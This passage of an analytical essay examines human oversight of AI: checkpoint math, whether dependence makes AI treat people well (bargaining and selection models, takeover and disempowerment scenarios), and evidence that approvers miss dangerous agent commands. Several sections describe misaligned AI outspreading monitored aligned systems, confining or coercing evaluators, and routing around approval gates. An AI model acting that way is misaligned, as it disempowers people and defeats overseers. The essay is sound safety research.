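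A value of 0.99 for *q* is generous if the checkpoint is a person. Even with the best screen, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved 24.2% of harmful requests. If a checkpoint missed errors at that rate, the limit for eight checkpoints would rise from 3.83% to about 63%. (The tasks differ, and those reviewers also refused some legitimate requests, which the formula assumes never happens.)

As AI improves, the formula requires fewer checks. If *p* rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the number of steps allowed between checks grows from 13 to 68, and at 0.999 it reaches 692. A sufficiently reliable AI could finish most jobs before the first intermediate check.

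### Does the anchor have to be a person?

Nothing in the impossibility result or the formula requires a human. A sensor, a database of published papers, or a rule somebody wrote years ago can also supply reference information. Li and colleagues say this themselves and expect designers to validate routine checks and then automate them. For work that a machine can check completely, such as a formal proof, they think live anchors could become almost unnecessary. People would still have to make sure beforehand that the specification matched what they wanted.

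Li and colleagues introduce their argument with Alan Turing's work on extending formal systems of mathematics by adding new axioms. Turing called the ability to recognise which extensions are valid "intuition", because no mechanical test always gets this right. The mathematics doesn't show that people can always get it right either, so it doesn't establish that they have an ability computers lack. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their result about the future. An anchor that overcame that limit would need an ability no computer has, and showing that any person or physical device has it would require a separate argument.

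They argue that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the goals of AI systems meant to serve human purposes. They illustrate this with an Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger he could claim a discount after his trip, although the airline didn't allow this. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument.

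This is a reasonable view about who ought to be in charge. Li and colleagues call it a "structural requirement", but an agent could run perfectly well with a goal that nobody authorised, so keeping people in charge is a policy. The claim doesn't cover AI that isn't meant to serve people, and it allows an institution to authorise a goal once and then leave the system to work. Li and colleagues also leave it to society to judge whether whoever sets the goal has a legitimate right to.

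### The authority on human values

One way to give people a central role again is to define them as the authority on human values. Jain and colleagues come close to this when they write that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. Bridgers and other co-authors also made the claim about human values, and a critic objected to it.

The critic thought that this worked for easy questions but failed on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts. They may even answer a question and then, when asked about their answer, disagree with it or prefer the conclusion of some non-human process. If people were always right about their values, this would be a paradox. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gives a more everyday example. Users said that urgency mattered most in deciding whether they wanted an AI to draft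 something for them, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Designs based on what users said did worse than designs that ignored it.

Bridgers replied that "definitionally accurate" meant that something is a human value only if humans hold it, not that people are good at stating or applying their values. On this view, an AI's action doesn't match human values if nobody would endorse it, even under the best conditions for thinking about it. Bridgers conceded that "accuracy" could mislead, and suggested calling people the source of information about human values instead. The critic agreed.

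They still disagreed about whether anyone has to be present. Bridgers and co-authors wanted people to review, for example, the principles an AI would follow. The critic answered that a committee of reviewers is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI could predict the committee's decision and use the prediction as feedback. If the prediction was accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. The critic added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's calculation.

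Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Checking this would take some human input, and more would be needed later because values change. But Bridgers accepted that people could contribute less once an AI had proved accurate, and said that the argument was mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring, not decisions made while a system is in use.

The critic seems right that something can be the source of information without being present. Tomorrow's sky will determine whether a rain forecast was correct, but people still plan picnics using the forecast. Bridgers is right that forecasters have to keep comparing their forecasts with the sky. That supports regular human checks on an AI's predictions, much like Christiano's coin, but doesn't require a person for each output.

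Unlike the weather, a person's choice can also give permission. This matters to doctors when a patient can't make decisions. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea of training a language model on a patient's own writing and records to predict which treatment the patient would choose. It reports that an early prototype of a similar system was up to 70.6% accurate. Relatives aren't obviously better, since they misjudge a patient's wishes in about a third of cases, according to a review cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026).

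Funer and Hempeler point out that even a near-perfect prediction is only evidence of what a patient would choose, whereas instructions that the patient wrote in advance are themselves a decision. Earp and colleagues agree that respecting patients takes more than satisfying their preferences, and they welcome a suggestion to combine prediction with advance instructions. The predictor would draft the instructions while the patient was still well, and the patient would correct and approve them.

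Nobody else can supply a person's own decision, however well they predict it. But a hospital could still treat an unconscious patient based on a prediction of what they would choose, and the medicine would work just as well without the patient's decision.

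## Does an AI that depends on people have reason to treat them well?

If an AI system needs people for something, such as labour, repairs or a judgement it can't make itself, it might look after them out of self-interest, much as a farmer looks after a herd. If so, designers could make AI safer by making it dependent on people, without having to give it good values first.

### Horses, dogs and steam engines

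In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, signing himself Cellarius, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought that machines were developing much faster than animals ever had and would eventually rule the earth. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to "treat us kindly" because they would depend on people just as people depend on livestock. They would need people to feed and repair them, dispose of dead machines and build new ones.

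Butler also saw how this could end. Machines would need people to continue their species only until they could reproduce by themselves, and he expected people to help them do it, since people stood to gain. He finished by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. (The letter also discusses courtship between steam engines, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant any of it.)

A more immediate problem with his comparison is that farmers depend on sheep and eat them. Butler answered that machines couldn't eat people, and that meat-eating had made animals happier on the whole. But although a farmer's need for a flock gives him a reason to keep it going, it doesn't give him a reason to be kind to any particular sheep.

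### States that need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think two things keep economies, states and cultures aligned. People steer them explicitly, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy something. These institutions also rely on human labour and thought, which aligns them implicitly. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

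Businesses serve people who can pay, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to serve in the secret police, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd.

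Governments that live mainly on oil revenue offer a rough natural experiment, because they need less tax from their citizens and can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states become less answerable to the public, and that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. AI could reduce a government's dependence on people more than oil does, because it could also replace soldiers and police.

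Dependence on people hasn't guaranteed them decent treatment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions that were run by people and relied on them have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that this reliance left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, though such a collapse can take longer than a lifetime.

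An AI's reason to treat people well seems to depend on whether they can withhold what they supply. A slave's work may be as necessary as a free worker's, but the free worker can strike more easily. Leverage is people's ability to withhold something an AI needs or to make it worse off, so being needed gives them leverage only if they can refuse.

### A system that needs its evaluators

Designers could try to create dependence deliberately, by building a system that can't succeed unless people evaluate its work. The argument for doing so, in its strongest form, has four steps:

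1. The system acts so as to succeed, and only an honest evaluation by living people counts as success.
2. People who are dead, ill, terrified or deceived can't give one.
3. The system therefore works against its own success if it harms its evaluators.
4. A more capable system understands this better, so it has a stronger reason to protect people as it improves.

The fourth step makes the idea attractive. A system restrained by an approval gate may look for a way around it, and a smarter system is more likely to find one. If the argument works, a smarter system would instead be more careful to keep its evaluators safe. A designer could strengthen the argument by making anyone's evaluation potentially relevant, so that the system could never be sure whom it would need next.

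The argument depends almost entirely on its first step, which could fail because a system might settle for an accurate prediction of the evaluation, or for something that only resembles an honest one. The discussion below assumes that the first step holds.

The system may still need very few people. If twelve evaluators are enough, its need for evaluators gives it no reason to protect anyone else. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against the idea that an AI would preserve humanity as an example of a species. It gives the example of three-toed sloths, which can be conserved by supporting a few thousand rather than a billion. The twelve evaluators would need to be awake, well informed and truthful, but they wouldn't need to be free to leave, since a prisoner can mark a mathematics paper correctly. A system that can't do without its evaluators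 even has a reason to confine them.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of livestock, as Butler did. People who were better at rearranging atoms would keep far fewer cows, because they would have other ways to get milk and meat. The page argues that even if a superintelligent AI kept humans alive, there is no real chance that it would keep them healthy, happy and free. That is probably too strong for a system that needs people's good judgement, since sick people judge badly, but this objection covers only health, not happiness or freedom.

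A designer could respond by having the evaluators rate how their own lives are going. The system might have to survey a large random sample of the world's population and count only answers given freely, so mistreating people would lower its score. But this works because the designer has given the system the goal of making people's lives go well by their own account. A system that really has that goal has a reason to treat people well whether or not it depends on them for anything else.

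### How much would the AI give up?

Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* to work out how well people would do if an AI needed them but didn't care about them. People as a group and AI systems as a group divide one unit of resources, with people getting a share *x* and AI systems getting 1 − *x*. Mohseni attributes goals to both sides based only on how they behave, so the model doesn't assume that an AI has an inner life.

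Three other quantities matter:

- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human support. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need people at all.
- *x̄* is the share people must receive to keep up the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on.
- *x*ₕ is the share that would make people as well off as they were before AI.

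If the AI takes everything, it produces a fraction *θ* of what it could produce with all the resources and full human support. If it leaves people a share of at least *x̄*, it produces 1 − *x*. So a deal is worth more to it than going alone only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, which means that *x* has to be less than 1 − *θ*. People come out ahead only if *x* is greater than *x*ₕ. A share that satisfies both sides and also keeps human support going exists only if

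*θ* < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

To find *x*ₕ, Mohseni gives people a payoff of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, so people can get the same payoff with a smaller share. They need *sx* = 1, which gives *x*ₕ = 1/*s*.

Suppose that AI makes resources held by humans five times as productive and that maintaining human support takes a tenth of all resources. Then *s* = 5, *x*ₕ = 0.2 and *x̄* = 0.1. The larger of the two shares is 0.2, so both sides can gain only while *θ* is below 0.8.

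| AI's independence, *θ* | Most the AI would give up | People's payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |

The condition doesn't include the AI's capability. If an AI gets ten times as much from each unit of resources, it does so both with and without human help, so the comparison doesn't change. Capability matters if it makes the AI more independent, which Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove. It might not, because people might keep finding new work that AI needs.

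Better technology also reduces the resources needed to satisfy people. With *s* = 20, people need only a twentieth of all resources to be as well off as before. The upkeep share *x̄* is then the larger of the two, and the limit on *θ* rises to 0.9. But if *θ* reaches 1, no value of *s* helps, because the AI loses something on every unit it leaves to people and gets nothing back.

The model also counters an argument based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that this principle could preserve well-paid human jobs because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni accepts that people might still add something, but it has to be worth more than the share that would make them as well off as they were before AI. In the last row of the table, people fall short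 of this because they add a tenth of the AI's output but need a fifth of the resources.

### The terms of the deal

Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. The division of gains depends on each side's bargaining power, which depends partly on how patient they are, how fast they can act and how firmly they can commit to an offer. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people get either just enough to keep them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is better for them.

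In the example, a share of 0.1 keeps people working and gives them a payoff of 0.39. If they would be left with 0.32 when talks failed, they would accept 0.39. The AI could offer this even if *θ* were 0 and it couldn't do anything without them. People would then be indispensable but have about 62% of what they had before AI. Much like the twelve evaluators, they would be kept fit for work and given nothing extra.

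An AI's reason to treat people well also depends on whether it can get what it needs from someone else. Mohseni proves that if it can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have without a deal, because the groups undercut one another. A million people who can each approve a prescription have little leverage unless they refuse together, while a small group that controls the supply of chips may have a lot. If so, the rest of humanity depends on how that group treats them.

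People can also have leverage over an AI that doesn't need them, by threatening to damage it. Let *γ* be the loss they can inflict if talks fail, as a fraction of the AI's full output. Suppose *θ* is 0.9 and *γ* is 0.15. Without a deal, the AI ends up with 0.75, so it would give people up to 0.25 to avoid the fight. That is more than the 0.2 they need. But the AI would produce 0.9 if people didn't exist, so it would be better off without them. The threat also weakens as the AI grows. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and people can do only the same damage as before, *γ* falls to 0.015. The AI would then give up at most 0.115, which is less than the 0.2 people need.

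An AI that cares about people can leave them enough even when it doesn't need them. Mohseni represents this by a weight *α*, where the AI's payoff is *α* times the human payoff plus 1 − *α* times its own output. When *θ* is 1, the AI will leave people as well off as before only if *α* is at least

*κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + 0.63)

where *κ* is the AI's output per unit of resources. With *x*ₕ at 0.2, the minimum is 24% when *κ* is 1, 76% when it is 10, and 97% when it is 100. These percentages depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so only the trend means much. The more an AI could do with the resources people use, the more it has to care about people to leave those resources alone.

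The trend isn't inevitable. If the resources people hold become more productive at the same rate as the AI, *κx*ₕ stays constant and the minimum stays at 24%. An AI whose goal can be satisfied also needs only limited resources, so Mohseni's claim that people will need almost perfect alignment depends on goals that can't be satisfied.

A dependent AI could promise to keep treating people well after it no longer needs them. The promise would be worth something if people could still enforce it later, but by then the AI might be able to outthink the enforcers. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments while people can still halt the move to independent AI. The paper also recommends tracking not only how capable AI is, but also how much of the labour, chips and power behind it still requires people.

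Butler's comparison with horses turned out to be apt. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

### Which systems spread?

The analysis so far treats the AI as a single party, but developers copy some systems and retire others. Mohseni also considers a population in which systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30% of their resources, misaligned systems still keep 85% on average, compared with 80% for aligned ones, so they spread faster and take over the population.

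Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, found a way for selection to favour helpful systems instead. Their model groups AI copies into lineages, such as all the copies of one model family. In each training and deployment cycle, a copy either helps people, which takes a fraction *c* of the resources it could use to multiply, or puts everything into multiplying. Selection favours whichever behaviour leaves more copies in the long run, so no copy has to reason about people's welfare.

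In normal times, an AI only loses by helping people unless they reward it. But copies of the same model share weights, hardware and suppliers, so they can all fail at once, and people then have to restore them. If people mostly restore the copies that helped, helping insures a copy against such a failure.

Suppose a shared failure happens in 2% of cycles, helping reduces growth by 10% in a normal cycle, people restore only helpful copies, and copies can't restore themselves. A lineage that never helps multiplies fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. One that helps a fifth of the time grows 2% less in a normal cycle, but people restore some of its copies after each failure. Over many cycles, a lineage that helps at this rate grows more than one that helps at any other rate.

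Dependence on people favours helpful AI systems only if people restore helpful copies more often than selfish ones. If people restore all copies equally, the helpful ones become less common, because only they use resources to help. Helping may make people healthier, richer and better at maintaining AI, but selfish lineages benefit from that as much as helpful ones.

People will sometimes restore the wrong copies, and lineages may learn to restore themselves. Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure and *t* the chance that people restore a helpful copy, so that they restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *t*. Let *R* be the lineage's own ability to recover, relative to what people can do for it. If people give no rewards in normal times, selection favours helping in this fraction of cases:

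*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)/(2*t* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*R*/(2*t* − 1)

Any result below 0 counts as 0. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage loses by helping when unhelpful copies get restored anyway, and the third is what it can do without people's help. With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.10, the formula gives:

| People's targeting accuracy, *t* | Lineage's own recovery, *R* | Share of helpful behaviour |
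|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10.2% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

Helpful behaviour disappears if people's accuracy falls to about 85.5%, even when the lineage can't recover at all without them. It also disappears once the lineage can recover about a fifth as well alone as with human help, however accurate people are. That limit is much lower than the 0.8 in Mohseni's example, but Mohseni's *θ* covers everything an AI produces, while *R* covers only recovery after a failure.

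Well-meaning engineers could weaken the incentive by making shared failures rarer. If these failures became a quarter as common, *p* would fall to 0.005 and the best possible result would drop from 20% to 5%. Rewards in normal times would help more. If helpful copies gain more from these rewards than they lose by helping, selection favours helping all the time.

### Staying dependent

Both conditions can stop holding. A lineage might put resources into its own recovery instead of helping people. Lo and Zhao found that this switch is abrupt, because selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. An AI population could also outgrow people's ability to restore it. Each copy would then get less human help, so its own ability to recover would matter more, even if that ability hadn't improved.

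People have to find out which AI systems are helpful and make sure those get restored. This takes effort, and people who don't do it benefit just as much. In the model, if everyone benefits equally from AI's help, the people who do the work gradually die out. Real people can pay someone to do it, so this result seems less worrying than the others, though it is a good reason not to rely on volunteers.

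Lo and Zhao also point out that some helpful behaviour may not be enough. In their model, helpful copies make the human population grow and selfish ones make it shrink, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more common. In one simulation, people needed AI to be helpful at least 32% of the time, but selection favoured only 20%.

People survived in that simulation because the AI couldn't recover without them. As the AI population grew, the human population shrank. With fewer people to restore copies, each shared failure cut the AI population more deeply, until it collapsed. The human population then recovered, and the AI population recovered later. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population can't shrink to zero in this version of the model, provided that AI's effect on people has an upper limit and that people's capacity to restore AI copies falls to zero as their numbers do.

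Full dependence can protect people even where it produces too little alignment. The AI treats people no better as they become scarcer, remaining helpful 20% of the time. People survive because whatever destroys them also cripples the AI, but a great many could die in each decline.

When AI could recover without people, the outcome depended on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52% of them AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations. In one run, people flourished after five shared failures in the first human generation. In another, which had only one such failure, they declined towards extinction. The five failures had slowed the AI down while the human population was still growing.

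The model leaves a lot out. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of their inputs. They also note that companies, more than people in general, decide which systems to deploy. A company whose AI system fails will presumably restore the version its customers pay for, which may be good for them and bad for everybody else.

### Too unimportant to harm

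Mohseni's model suggests that people have most to fear once AI no longer needs them. Matthew Barnett holds nearly the opposite view. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he proposed giving AI agents legal rights, such as the rights to own property and sign contracts, so that they could pursue their goals openly. In the discussion that followed, Barnett argued that as human labour loses its importance, AI can harm people more easily but has less reason to. He gave the example of hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of anyone's plans. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them, but nobody needs to while they lack that power.

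An AI's dependence on people can harm them as well as help them. People whose cooperation is essential can use that leverage to get a better deal, but they can also block what the AI is trying to do, which gives it a reason to coerce them or find a way around them.

Barnett anticipated the reply that people often kill wild animals without malice, for instance by clearing a forest. He gave three reasons why people would fare better than wild animals do. People can negotiate, trade and make agreements. AI systems may adopt norms against harming less capable agents, because each system could one day be the less capable one. And people may be able to enhance their own abilities, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers.

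A critic in the same discussion objected that norms hold among humans because nearly everyone is strongly motivated to follow them. Without that motivation, the critic argued, somebody has to enforce the rules against everyone who would gain by breaking them, including the enforcers, and the AI systems could all gain by agreeing among themselves to take what people own. Barnett replied that even then people would probably not be worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He thought they could still expect something like a comfortable retirement, though he said he hadn't fully defended this.

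Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's view. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, they stop gaining when it stops dealing with them, but they don't lose anything. They end up worse off only if the AI also wants what they have. It could get that without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

Many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers and ranchers who wanted the land but had no other quarrel with them, so their example doesn't settle the matter in Barnett's favour. Barnett is right that an independent AI would have one less reason to harm people, but it could still have others, depending on its goals and how much it wants.

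### One signature and a power station

An AI's output can depend on one person's judgement, and an AI population can depend on human labour. Either kind of dependence can occur without the other, but people who argue that dependent AI will be kind often conflate them.

In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, physicians can delay any prescription, but they don't run the servers, and the app could keep writing prescriptions even if they all resigned. An ordinary chatbot, by contrast, answers without waiting for anyone, but it would stop working if people stopped running power stations and replacing broken chips.

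Kulveit and colleagues describe how governments had to take workers and soldiers seriously because the whole society depended on their labour. A manager who has to approve a $40,000 invoice can stop only that payment, and a deputy can sign if the manager is on holiday. The approval step is a useful control on the payment, but it gives the AI agent no reason to care about the manager's wellbeing, let alone anyone else's.

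Could approval requirements add up to leverage on the scale of a society? Suppose that every important action by every AI needed someone's approval. If all the approvers refused together, everything would stop, just as in a general strike. But Mohseni's *θ* measures what AI could do without people's support, and most approval requirements are policies, which whoever controls the software can drop. An AI that must ask permission for everything today may therefore already have a *θ* close to 1. Requiring approval then makes it look dependent without giving people much to bargain with. (There would also be strong economic pressure to drop the requirement long before any strike.)

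Letting people decide whether to restore failed systems would come closer to joining the two kinds of dependence. If a failed model could return to service only with a person's agreement, and no AI could carry out the repair, a single decision would affect whether a whole lineage continued. By Lo and Zhao's reasoning, that would favour helpful systems if the people deciding could tell which ones had helped. Those people would also have to be willing to leave a profitable model switched off.

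## Do people exercise judgement when a design requires it?

Doubts about how well people supervise machines long predate AI agents. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in industrial plants. The more the machine does, the less practice operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. Improving the machine makes this worse, because the remaining failures are rare and difficult.

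Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising an agent wears down the attention, skill and critical thinking that supervision needs, and that current products make this worse. Theirs is a position paper, so its support comes from other people's studies, which concern several different problems:

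- Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.
- Anchoring happens when a person sees the machine's answer before forming their own and ends up close to it.
- Approval fatigue comes from answering too many requests.
- Loss of situation awareness means that the person no longer knows what the system has done or what state it is in.
- Loss of skill means that the person gets worse at the underlying work because they have stopped doing it.

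A remedy for automation bias may do nothing for fatigue, since even a sceptical expert can fail to read the two-hundredth prompt of the day. Likewise, rest may not help a doctor who has automation bias.

### Bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

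The group with the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

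The difference between the groups' scores doesn't quite measure automation bias, because the other group got useful help on the same three cases and would probably have scored higher even if the first group had spotted and ignored every error. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with an assistant that is sometimes wrong do worse than physicians without one.

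An earlier experiment found an effect too large to explain in this way. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

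| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists working alone would presumably get more than one mammogram in five right, so the wrong suggestions must have pulled many of them away from answers they could have reached themselves. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. (The researchers designed the suggestions to mislead. A real product with a 30% error rate would probably lose its users' trust fairly soon.)

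One remedy is to tell people when to doubt a recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six cases, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its recommendation for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

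The traffic light's rating was an average from three AI models of different families. The physicians therefore did better partly because ratings from other AI models showed them where to look. The light would stay green for any mistake the models shared, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that such mistakes could be fairly common.

Explanations of AI recommendations seem to help less than one might hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation didn't remove the effect.

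### Answering first

The usual remedy for anchoring is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. This also lets researchers measure harm more cleanly, by counting the correct answers that people abandon.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians. Each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

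The physicians were only moderately good at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did.

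So people who have already written down the right answer can still be talked out of it by a citation. This isn't exactly thoughtless, since evidence ought to change a doctor's mind. But a design that requires the doctor's judgement relies on the doctor noticing when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and here they mostly didn't. (The numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have differed in other ways.)

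Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so their results can't show how much answering first helps. According to *AI Consilium*, Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2026 that included both orders. Physicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. But physicians working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

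The most direct support comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which Mitchell and colleagues cite. It found that people relied on AI less blindly when the software made them think before accepting its suggestion. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike such systems, which is a problem for any step that a manager can switch off.

Answering first also helps when a doctor's final answers always match the AI's, because the recorded first answers show whether the doctor agreed with it or merely copied it. However, answering first requires the doctor to do the whole job every time, and it suits some decisions much better than others. It is practical for a diagnosis, but a programmer can't sensibly write down their own version of each command that a coding agent is about to run.

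### After fifty prompts

Coding agents produce many requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence about whether they exercise judgement, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad.

In a better test, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and at some point in each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

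An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic published these results in an announcement that the classifier would replace manual approval by default, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Hossain and colleagues' participants caught far more, even with the least informative screen, but half the requests they saw were harmful and they had nothing else to do. Someone who is trying to finish a piece of software and has just seen 50 harmless prompts is more like Anthropic's testers.

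Many developers avoid reading permission prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases, and in 80 of those the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically. Users who don't allow this can face hundreds of prompts in a session, according to the paper.

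Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes can still be careless about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review may not reveal what they missed, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

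Developers who knew about security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. Whatever the reason, warning people about the danger doesn't seem promising as a remedy on its own. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

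In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, using 11,429 public reviews over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

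Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code got better. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That seems hasty, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on, however closely they read it. Approval rates can't show which explanation is right without an independent measure of what the reviewers should have approved, which Anthropic's planted command provides.

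### Fewer questions, more rest

Developers could ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently object when asked about something they have a view on. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in it.

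Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing the person all the changes together. Related changes are easier to understand side by side. This works for edits the person can undo, but doesn't help with an email the agent has already sent.

They also recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long jobs among several reviewers. They support these with research on other kinds of work, including a 2015 study of rest and vigilance and a study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating code reviewers too, but didn't test it.

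Based on Anthropic's figures, a break that fully restored a tired tester would raise the share of dangerous commands the tester refused from roughly 5% to roughly 17%. About five out of six would still get through, because most testers were already approving the dangerous command before fatigue set in.

### Losing track and losing skill

A person can be alert and still not know what an agent has been doing. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. This may have been sensible, because most had broken the work into small tasks that finished quickly.

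The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, when the code was unfamiliar because they hadn't written it. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the code was organised. When developers asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed something else.

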